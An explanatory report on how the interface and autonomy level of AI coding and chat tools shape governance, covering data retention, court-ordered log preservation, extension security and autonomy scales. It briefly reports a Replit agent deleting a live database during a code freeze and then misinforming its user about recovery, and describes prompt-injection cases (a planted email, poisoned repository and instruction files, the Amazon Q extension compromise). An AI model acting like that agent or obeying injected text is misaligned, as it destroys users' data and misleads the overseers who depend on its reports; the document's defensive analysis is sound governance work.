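# How the interface and autonomy of an AI tool shape its governance

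## What are delivery surfaces and autonomy levels?

A delivery surface is the kind of product through which a person or a program uses an AI model. The same model can answer questions on a web page, complete lines of code in a programmer's editor, or work through a task unattended on a remote machine. An autonomy level is the extent to which a system's designers have set it up to operate without its user's involvement. Both affect governance, meaning how people oversee a tool, limit what it may do and answer for the results. Approving a model for staff settles little unless the company also knows which product they will use it through and how much that product does before anyone checks.

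Most of the evidence comes from software development, where programmers use every kind of surface daily. Some of it will not apply to other fields, because code has safeguards that other work often lacks, as Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Software Engineering*. Automated tests can catch a bad change to code before it does harm, but there is no comparable check for a legal letter.

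### The parts of an AI tool

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, context, tools and permissions. Context is the material the model works from, such as the conversation so far or the contents of a file. The instructions usually begin with a system prompt, which the product's maker places ahead of the user's messages.

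A tool call is a request by the model to use a tool, for example to run a command or read a file. The model produces only the request, and the harness carries it out or blocks it. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for Anthropic's coding agent, the agent is told to fix failing tests. It might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Each result goes back into the context and shapes the next request.

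Everything in that loop's context is text, so a model can mistake text in a web page, file or message it has fetched for an instruction. Such text is called a prompt injection. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent searching an inbox, where one email tells it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The damage depends on which tools the model can use, so a model that cannot send email could not forward the messages. Anthropic remarks that policy debate centres on the model, although a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model.

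### One bug on five surfaces

Suppose an online shop's payment function sometimes charges a customer twice. When a connection drops, the shop's software sends the payment request again, and the function treats the repeat as a new purchase. A developer sets out to fix the bug.

On a web chat page such as ChatGPT, the developer supplies the context by copying the function and a description of the fault into the message box. If the cause is in another file, the model has no way to find it. The model replies with text, which the developer pastes into the project and runs on their own machine. The shop's code stays the same until a person changes it, so the developer can stop the AI by ignoring its answer.

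An editor plugin adds AI to an editor the developer already uses. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, treats GitHub Copilot as the archetype. The plugin gathers the context itself, in the simplest case from the open file. When the developer starts typing a check for repeated requests, the plugin suggests the remaining lines. The developer accepts or declines them and is still the one who runs the code.

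An AI-first editor is a code editor built or rebuilt around AI. One current example is Grok Build, which was called Cursor until 30 November 2026 and keeps Cursor's harness, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The developer can describe the fault in a sentence and let the harness find the relevant files. The model proposes edits, perhaps to several files at once, which the developer can review before applying. Developers may no longer run the code themselves, because agents in the editor can open an application to check a change, either on the user's computer or on a cloud machine. The developer can still stop the agent or discard the edits, but did not choose most of what the model read.

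An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to a model. Suppose the shop pays a small firm for a code-repair service that runs on Anthropic's API. The firm is an integrator, a company that builds its own product on a model provider's API. It writes the system prompt, decides which of the shop's files to send, and runs the code or arranges for the shop to run it. It also decides which tool calls go through. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a rule that forbids a tool applies even in the most permissive mode. If no such rule applies, the kit checks the permission mode, then any rules that allow the tool, and finally an approval function the integrator wrote. The shop's developer can stop a repair midway only if the integrator has built a way to do so.

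The model provider can stop the whole service. Cursor was an integrator, and OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end the editor's access to its models on 12 November. Engadget reports that OpenAI temporarily extended access that day without saying for how long.

An agentic platform is a service on which agents carry out multi-step tasks, often in the background and sometimes in teams. One example is the browser version of Claude Code. Scripps AI Enablement's *Claude Code* notes that this version runs tasks on cloud machines managed by Anthropic, and Anthropic says the work continues after the user disconnects. The developer can post the bug report in Slack, a workplace chat service, and get back a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before it enters the shared code. The agent finds the context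 it needs in the project and runs the tests itself. To interrupt the agent, the developer has to check on it while it works, and in practice the pull request review may be the first time anyone sees the work.

So the last easy moment to refuse comes later on some surfaces than on others, and the records they leave differ too. A buyer also can't assume that a stop control exists. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found a pause or stop mechanism documented for 20. Four autonomous agents had none documented, and some business platforms offered only a switch that halts every agent at once. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have undocumented controls, but these would be hard to use in an emergency.

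### Five roles for the user

The bug example combines where the AI is used with how much it does alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) isolate autonomy by asking what role the user keeps. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system.

| Level | The user's role | Control the product must offer | Examples as of June 2025 |
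|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Invocation or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Taking over the agent's work and handing it back | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
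| 4 | Approver: responds when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer: watches through activity logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

(OpenAI's product named Operator sits, confusingly, at the collaborator level.)

To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine the same agent at five levels, with the same model, tools and computer. Each time, the user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms once the user has opened a browser. At level 2, it drafts a plan, and the user deletes some steps and keeps the data analysis for themselves. At level 3, the user can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but cannot take it over. At level 4, the agent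 shows its plan for information only and returns to the user when it needs something, such as a password. At level 5, the user receives a finished report.

The difference between consultant and approver is easy to miss. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. With the payment bug, the level 3 agent would ask how the shop wants to handle a repeated request, and the level 4 agent would choose a method and ask permission to apply it. The vendor of either product could truthfully advertise that a human stays in the loop.

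### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, which is how well a system performs. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined job. By contrast, some scales come close to assuming that autonomy grows as models improve. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher autonomy comes with advances in capability.

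They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. (They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action.) In practice, an agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do almost nothing, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

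Because agency and autonomy are separate, whoever governs the tool can limit either one. The shop can take away the agent's access to the live payment system, which lowers its agency, or require approval before each command, which lowers its autonomy. Approval works only if someone checks the commands carefully, while removing access limits the damage even if nobody does. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates and the Allowed Autonomy Level scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) both depend on separating what an agent can do from what it may do on its own.

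Usage data gives the design view some support. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before handing control back to its user. The 99.9th percentile, which represents the longest runs, rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If capability alone set autonomy, each new model should have produced a jump. The company suggests that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed. These are one company's figures for one tool, and they measure how people used it, which is not quite the same as how its designers set it up.

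Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help and then with more and more, and assigning the level at which it passes some threshold of success. But an agent that could pass unaided would be rated level 5 even if its makers had built it to ask permission constantly, so the test seems to measure capability too. They do recognise the underlying problem that most evaluation of agents still consists of capability benchmarks.

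### A surface does not fix a level

Claude Code runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands), in editors, in a desktop application and in a browser. Anthropic describes the underlying loop as identical on all of these surfaces. A user can start a long task on the web and then move it into the terminal.

One surface can also carry several autonomy levels. When it joined SpaceX, Cursor described its history as a move from completing the next few lines of code to building AI teammates that take on real work. Staufer and colleagues apply the Feng levels to their 30 products and find that a single product's ordinary chat may sit at level 1 while its "deep research" function runs at levels 3 to 5. They worry that users of such a product may not anticipate which request will set off real actions.

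In Claude Code, users can change the agent's autonomy level by pressing Shift+Tab, while the surface, model and tools stay the same. In Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In Auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate automatic check, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. Auto is now the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

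Delivery surface and autonomy level are separate dimensions, but they correlate. Knowing a tool's surface therefore helps in guessing its level, though it doesn't settle it. Staufer and colleagues place chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person designs the agent at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent can then run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. Defaults can also differ by surface. When Anthropic introduced Auto mode, developers could enable it in the terminal with a command, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the desktop application kept it off until the organisation's settings allowed it.

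### The case against a single ladder

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the Feng levels for rating risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for undersea robots. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a similar kind of scale. In *INSYTE*, a paper led from the University of York, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues argue that such scales have lost much of their usefulness. They criticize the use of a single scale in general, but their objection also applies to the Feng levels.

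A single autonomy level combines characteristics that can vary independently. For example, one tool for the payment bug might read the entire payment system and diagnose the fault, but leave every edit to the developer. Another might edit only the line the developer points to, then put the change straight into the live shop. These tools automate different functions and need different safeguards, but a single level would not show this. Porter and colleagues credit Parasuraman and colleagues with an early remedy, published in 2000, which rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

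They add that a low number can mislead, because a system at "just" level 1 or 2 may sound safe while operating in fast-changing surroundings that make it hard to control. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. A level 3 car on one scale relies on a human to take over, while a level 3 ship on another scale does not.

Their alternative rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the scores on a radar chart, with one axis per dimension. Two dimensions concern design: how far the system works without explicit rules, and how well it adapts to change. Two cover the breadth and depth of its tasks, and two cover the variety and pace of change in its surroundings. The last two measure how far it can work without intervention and how far it can work without oversight. Scoring these separately distinguishes an agent that needs constant watching but no steering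 from one that needs neither, whereas the Feng ladder could put both at level 5.

Six possible scores on eight axes allow 6⁸ combinations, about 1.7 million. This detail helps engineers describe a system but makes purchasing rules harder to write. None of the axes matches one of Parasuraman's four functions, so a buyer would still have to ask whether a tool may act or only advise. The Feng levels are still useful for naming the user's role if the mode and task are stated alongside the level. Hassan and colleagues' ladder for software tools assigns levels without these details. It lists GitHub Copilot as an example of level 2 and Claude Code as aiming for level 3, though Copilot now includes an agent and Claude Code's behaviour changes with its mode. They also use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to formulate goals, so their numbers and Feng's are not interchangeable.

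Other critics would drop the scale or change what it applies to. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that laws that refer to "varying levels of autonomy", such as the EU's AI Act, mistake a difference in how systems are built for a difference of degree. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) keeps the levels but assigns them to individual skills. An agent moves up a level on a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and it drops back automatically when its work gets worse. Under this scheme, the shop's agent might correct documentation unattended but still need a person's recorded approval to change how the shop charges cards.

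## What concerns come with a web chat interface?

On a plain chat page, the user carries out every action, so most concerns are about information. Staff may paste in material their employer would not want to share, then paste the answers into their work without indicating that they came from an AI tool.

### Into the chat and out again

Suppose the shop's developer pastes the faulty payment function into a chat page, along with a few lines of the payment log that show the double charge and include a customer's name and email address. The browser sends everything to the provider, which saves the exchange to the developer's account. Another company now holds the customer's details, and the shop has no list of what the provider received unless the developer kept one.

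Deleting the chat only partly solves the problem. ChatGPT removes it from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. But OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats that OpenAI has already unlinked from the account. If the developer uploaded the log as a file, ChatGPT may have saved a separate copy, which remains until the developer deletes it too.

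People may also read the chat. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and outside contractors see consumer content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action brought by two users in September 2026, which alleges that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI openly provides for some outside review, but the scale and lack of consent are so far only allegations.

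The developer copies the corrected function from the chat into the shop's code without the question, the model's name or the date. The project's history lists the developer as the author. A colleague who wonders six months later why the function ignores some repeated requests has to ask the developer, who has to find the chat. Asking the model again may give a different answer, because the provider can change the model or its system prompt.

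The evidence on a separate question, whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, is mildly reassuring. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then extended the results without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how long this took or in code quality, whether or not the original code was written with AI. But the experiment used only one application, and most of the people accepting the AI's suggestions were professionals who could read the code.

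### Retention and training by account type

What happens to the customer's details depends heavily on whether the developer used a consumer or business account. Anthropic publishes separate terms for consumers (*How long do you store my data?*) and businesses (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). OpenAI makes a similar distinction.

| Account | How long the provider normally keeps content | Use for training |
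|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI, business chat | Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers set the period; otherwise until a user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Not by default |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store more | Only if the customer opts in |
| Anthropic, consumer | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | If the user allows it |
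| Anthropic, business chat | Until a user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Only with explicit permission |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days, unless a feature or agreement sets another period | Only with explicit permission |

Legal duties or a suspected breach of the rules can extend all of these periods. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven, on both business and consumer accounts.

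A provider that does not train on a chat may still store it. OpenAI, for example, does not train on temporary chats but may keep a copy for 30 days. Training is also harder to reverse than storage. If a Claude user turns off the training setting, Anthropic excludes their chats from future training but does not remove them from training runs already under way or from finished models. The terms depend on the account rather than the tool, so Anthropic's consumer terms also apply to Claude Code when someone signs in with a personal plan.

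Under zero data retention, the strictest arrangement, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. This option is mostly unavailable on chat pages. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes consumer plans and the chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans from it. A company that wants its provider to keep nothing will usually have to use another interface.

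Providers do have a safety reason to keep data. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, even for business customers whose data it had not previously kept. It defended the change in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Someone planning a cyberattack can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it may never detect the pattern.

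Regulated businesses objected to the retention requirement, and companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use, Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic then proposed to run its automated checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud account, and gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the models until that was ready. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design, in which OpenAI's staff receive a limited warning signal but cannot read the content. Both schemes are for organisations, so someone using a consumer chat page still relies on the provider's retention policy and their own settings.

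### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also override retention policies. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had asked for the order in case the logs contained evidence. As a result, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted and expected to be gone within 30 days, storing them separately.

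According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and ordinary API use. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had nothing to preserve from the zero-retention customers. Team was a paid plan for workplaces, so buying a business account did not necessarily exempt a company's chats. The programmer Simon Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a massive competitive disadvantage, since API customers could switch to a provider not under such an order.

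OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were. In October 2025, OpenAI described the remaining data as limited, dating from April to September 2025, and accessible only to a small legal and security team.

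In a separate dispute, the publishers sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out Enterprise, Edu, Business (formerly Team) and API customers. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce all 20 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

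Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that Stein accepted users' privacy interests as sincere but found them adequately protected because the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the parties could do with the material. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been wiretapped, because the users had submitted their messages voluntarily. Removing names helps the customer in the payment log, but it may do less for a pasted business plan, whose contents could identify its owner.

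OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied, and that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in its own litigation. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). By July the publishers were asking for sanctions, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* lists the deletion of chat logs among their accusations. A provider in a lawsuit can therefore face complaints from users for keeping their chats and from its opponents for deleting them.

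### Work done on personal accounts

Employers commonly worry about staff doing company work on their own accounts. Suppose the shop pays for ChatGPT Enterprise but the developer, out of habit, asks about the payment bug on a personal Plus account. OpenAI may then train on the exchange unless the developer has opted out. The shop cannot set the retention period or delete the chat when the developer leaves. The preservation order also covered Plus accounts, but not Enterprise workspaces like the shop's.

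The shop also loses its record of chats on personal accounts, because they never enter the workspace's logs. Enterprise customers can get logs of their workspace's activity through a compliance service, but OpenAI keeps those logs for only 30 days, so a customer who wants a longer history has to download them continuously.

For the same reason, it is hard to measure how common the practice is. An employer's logs miss the use the employer wants to count. Surveys probably give estimates that are too low, because staff have to admit to something that may break company policy. Security companies can count visits to chat sites on their customers' networks, but they miss personal phones, and they sell products meant to solve the problem. Estimates also depend on whether they count using AI at work, using a personal account for it, or pasting confidential material. Borg and colleagues remark that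 many users still copy and paste from web browsers, but only as background, and they do not say whose accounts those users were on.

Employees can still use a tool through personal accounts after their company bans it at work. When companies restricted their own access to Anthropic's most capable models over the 30-day rule, their employees could still buy consumer plans.

### App builders in the browser

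Someone who gets code from an ordinary chat page still needs to know where to put it and how to run it. Browser-based app builders such as Lovable, Bolt.new, v0 and Replit remove that requirement. The user describes an application, and the service writes the code, runs it and gives it a web address. A shop manager who has never programmed could publish a returns form in an afternoon and start collecting customers' addresses.

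The form may look finished and still let any visitor read every address. Trying it out would not reveal this, because a form with no access rules still works for the person filling it in. In their review, Michels and colleagues describe a large example, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose creator said they had not written any of its code. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database lacked row-level security, the rules that control which records each user can see. The gap exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which software uses to prove its identity, and about 4.75 million database records.

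Michels and colleagues report two wider scans that give some idea of the scale. In October 2025, Escape.tech examined roughly 1,400 applications built with AI and found 2,038 serious vulnerabilities and more than 400 exposed secrets, such as passwords or keys. In May 2026, another security company, RedAccess, said it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data.

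The first scan found an average of about 1.5 serious flaws per application, while only 1.3% of the items in the second held sensitive data. These results are compatible because many flawed applications contain nothing worth stealing. Neither figure shows that the builders produce worse software than people do. That would require a comparison with similar applications written by hand. Security companies also have a commercial interest in finding flaws. The individual cases in the review show that such failures happen, but not how often, because Michels and colleagues stopped collecting cases once they saw a pattern.

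The same problem can occur without a browser interface. In March 2025 a founder without technical training advertised Enrichlead, a paid service built entirely with the Cursor editor. Within 48 hours outsiders were exploiting its exposed keys and getting round its paywall, and the founder soon shut it down. As with apps made in these builders, the person publishing Enrichlead could not inspect it. The builders make it easier to publish an app this way because they also do the hosting, which might otherwise have brought in a technically minded colleague.

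Another concern is that some people can generate working software but cannot debug it, secure it or recover it after a failure, according to an analysis of 518 practitioners' accounts that Michels and colleagues cite. Even experienced users can have problems. In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and then gave its user wrong information about whether the data could be recovered.

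### What a plain chat page cannot do

There is a good case that ordinary chat is still the safest interface for many jobs. The model only returns text, so even a disastrous command does nothing until a person runs it. Willing also points out that a model processing one customer service transcript has access only to that transcript, while an agent connected to a company's systems can reach far more data.

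Copying each result out of the chat by hand slows users down, which limits how many mistakes can get through in a day. It also gives them a chance to check the result, but they do not always take it. A developer in a hurry can paste a function without reading it, and someone who can't read code gains little from the chance to check it. With a letter or a summary, the user can at least read the text before sending it.

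The argument holds for a conversation in which the model has no tools, but chat products now offer much more. Staufer and colleagues found ordinary chat and a far more autonomous research function in the same product. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps. If the user connects their email, the model may read messages that the user never chose to paste, including any that contain a prompt injection. If the model can also send messages, results can leave the chat without the user copying them. An employer that approves "chat" therefore has to specify which functions and connections it means.

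When a chat uses data from a connected app, OpenAI stores that data with the conversation. Disconnecting the app stops further access, but the data already used in the chat remains until the user deletes the chat.

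## What changes when the AI works inside a code editor?

An AI tool inside a code editor usually runs on the developer's machine, which often holds the rest of the shop's code and the developer's work passwords and keys. Because the harness gathers the context sent to the model, the developer can no longer easily list what has left the shop.

### What a plugin can read and do

Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is the most useful example because Cursor and several other AI-first editors began as modified copies of it. Its plugins, called extensions, run in a separate process with the same permissions as the editor. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension can therefore read and write files on the machine, make network requests, start other programs and change a project's settings. All extensions get these permissions, whether they are spelling checkers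 or AI coding agents.

Microsoft restricts extensions largely to keep the editor stable. An extension cannot alter the editor's own interface code because, according to VS Code's *Extension Capabilities Overview*, such changes could slow the editor down or break whenever Microsoft redesigns it. VS Code's *Using Proposed API* also bars developers from publishing an extension on Microsoft's Marketplace if it relies on functions that Microsoft is still testing. Neither rule would stop an extension from reading a file of customer addresses.

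Most of the protection against a malicious extension comes before it runs. Microsoft scans every new extension and update for malware, and VS Code asks users to confirm they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. If Microsoft later confirms that an extension is malicious, the editor uninstalls it automatically. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), a study that ran selected extensions in a monitored copy of the editor, found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of its collection. Not all suspicious behaviour is malicious, and the study predates the publisher prompt, so the figure is only a rough guide to the risk today.

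### What an AI-first editor adds

An agent runs into Microsoft's restrictions on editor extensions sooner than a spelling checker does. *The IDE Plugin Is the Product Now*, a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that Microsoft designed its extension interface for an editor that a person operates, and that agents need to do much of the operating themselves. A plugin maker who wants a screen where the developer approves a large change piece by piece has to build it in a sealed panel that cannot modify the editor directly. Looking up code elsewhere in the project can also require going through another process, and an agent may make a dozen such lookups in a single turn.

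A company that controls the whole program can remove these obstacles. It can keep an index of the project alongside the open files, so that the AI can quickly find the retry code three files away when asked about double charges. It can also design the approval screen for changes to many files. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model released that March, lists the agent's tools: reading and editing files, running commands, searching the code by exact text or by meaning, and searching the web. Cursor trained the model in the same harness that its customers use. A plugin maker could do that too, but would still have to work within someone else's editor.

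Makers of modified editors have to merge Microsoft's security fixes into their own copies promptly. Microsoft's terms allow only its own products to use its Marketplace, so these editors get extensions elsewhere, often from a registry called Open VSX. An employer can't assume that Microsoft's malware scans cover an extension from another registry.

The two surfaces are getting harder to distinguish. VS Code now has a window for managing agents, and GitHub Copilot sessions in it can run commands. Microsoft controls both the editor and, through its ownership of GitHub, the editor's best-known AI plugin. Most of the concerns that follow apply to both surfaces, but they are more acute for an agent that searches and runs commands than for a tool that completes lines.

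### Private code sent out as context

Cursor's agent sends its model a prompt that includes information about recent files, the user's earlier messages and the current task, then adds whatever it finds while searching. In one sample task in Cursor's report, adapted from its engineers' real sessions, the developer pastes an error message, points to some lines in one file and to the live service's logs, and asks for a fix. On the chat page, the shop's developer copied a few lines of the payment log, with one customer's details. If they made the same kind of request about the payment bug in the editor, the agent could search the whole log, including every customer's details.

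The provider's retention and training terms still depend on the account, as they do for chat. An employer can also limit what leaves the machine. For example, GitHub lets organisations exclude chosen content from Copilot. Dictation is one route that is easy to overlook. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes separate policies for whether dictated speech goes to a cloud service and whether a language model tidies the transcript. The employer's monitoring can create another copy, because administrators can choose to record the content of Copilot sessions and the user's identity.

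### The developer's credentials

An agent that runs commands usually runs them with the developer's permissions. If the developer has logged in to a cloud account from the terminal, the agent's commands may work there too, including one that deletes a database. Some harnesses run certain commands without asking first, so the developer may not get a chance to object.

Plugins can also steal credentials. StepSecurity, which sells tools for controlling extensions, reports that 15 malicious plugins for JetBrains editors took AI API keys from 70,000 developers. Anyone with such a key can send requests to the model at the key owner's expense. The company also describes a malicious release of Cline, a coding plugin, that silently installed a separate AI agent on developers' machines.

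The most dependable protection is to keep powerful credentials off the machine. A developer fixing the payment function needs test data and perhaps a test account with the card processor, but rarely needs the key to the live account.

### Automatic updates and the Amazon Q compromise

The Cline release shows that even a developer who chooses an extension carefully can receive different code in an update the following week. In July 2025, this happened to users of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

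AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the company's account of how an attacker added malicious code to the extension. AWS kept the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository, and its automated build system held an access token for that repository with excessive permissions. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add the malicious code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It found that the malicious code had reached users but had failed to run because of a syntax error.

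Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the attacker meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), adds that the code tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. So the attacker apparently wanted Amazon's AI agent to do the deleting, with whatever access the developer had.

In its first bulletin, on 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no end users were affected. In the updated version of 25 July, it acknowledged that the code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0. AWS said in both versions that nobody suffered damage, but a customer who read only the first would have had little reason to look for malicious code on its developers' machines.

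Checking the publisher would not have helped, because the publisher was Amazon. An employer that had approved only a specific earlier version would have been safe. Delaying the update might also have helped, if someone noticed the problem in time.

In VS Code 1.123, Microsoft added a two-hour delay before new versions of extensions install automatically, according to The Hacker News' *VS Code Adds 2-Hour Extension Auto-Update Delay to Limit Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). Developers quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that people often discover compromised releases only days or weeks later. Extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt, OffSeq's *VS code forces 2 hour cool down for most integrations* reports, so Copilot updates install without the delay. Since version 1.125, administrators have been able to set a different delay, according to NT Compatible. A long delay also holds back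 security fixes unless someone installs them by hand.

### Untrusted text in a repository

Developers often open code that strangers wrote, such as a free library or a proposed change from an outside contributor, and any of it may contain a prompt injection. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges such problems in AWS's plugins and in Kiro, its AI-first editor. An attack required the developer to have a chat open and the agent to access a malicious file, but some commands could then run without confirmation. In some cases, a person looking at the file might not have seen the hidden text.

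Instruction files make this harder to prevent, because agents are supposed to obey them and anyone who can change the repository can usually change them.

A project can also cause harm without misleading a model. In June 2026 AWS disclosed a flaw in a component shared by its Amazon Q plugins for four editors. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), if a user opened a malicious project and told the editor that they trusted it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The trust requirement is a weak barrier, since developers who want to work on a project have an obvious reason to say they trust it. Switching to another of the four editors would not have helped, and the only remedy AWS offered was to update.

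### The model under Composer 2

AI-first editors also raise the question of whose model the developer is using. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributed its improvement to continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further, but did not name that model. Users then found references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

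Moonshot confirmed the connection the next day in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. It congratulated Cursor and said that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation, which Cursor used through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's technical report does name Kimi K2.5, and says the company chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and running costs, among other things. When the next model came out, Cursor's *Composer 2.5 is now live!* listed the Kimi base openly.

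Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model, Kimi, accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2. That may explain why the two models perform differently. It would not satisfy a customer whose rules exclude models from particular companies or countries, because those rules depend on where a model came from. Someone choosing "Composer 2" from a menu at launch had no way to apply such a rule.

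The omission does not mean that Moonshot received customers' code. Kimi K2.5 is an open model that other companies can run on their own machines, and Moonshot said that Fireworks hosted it. A buyer therefore has to ask separately where the model came from and who processes the code.

Cursor had a commercial reason to want its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. OpenAI's later notice that it would cut off Cursor's access suggests this dependence was a risk. A business dispute can change which models an AI-first editor offers and which one is the default. Cursor made Composer 2.5 the default as soon as it was released, although users could still select its predecessor.

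### Reviewing one line and reviewing many files

A developer who has started typing a check for repeated payments already knows what the next line should do. If the plugin suggests that line, they can compare it with what they had in mind while the surrounding code is on screen.

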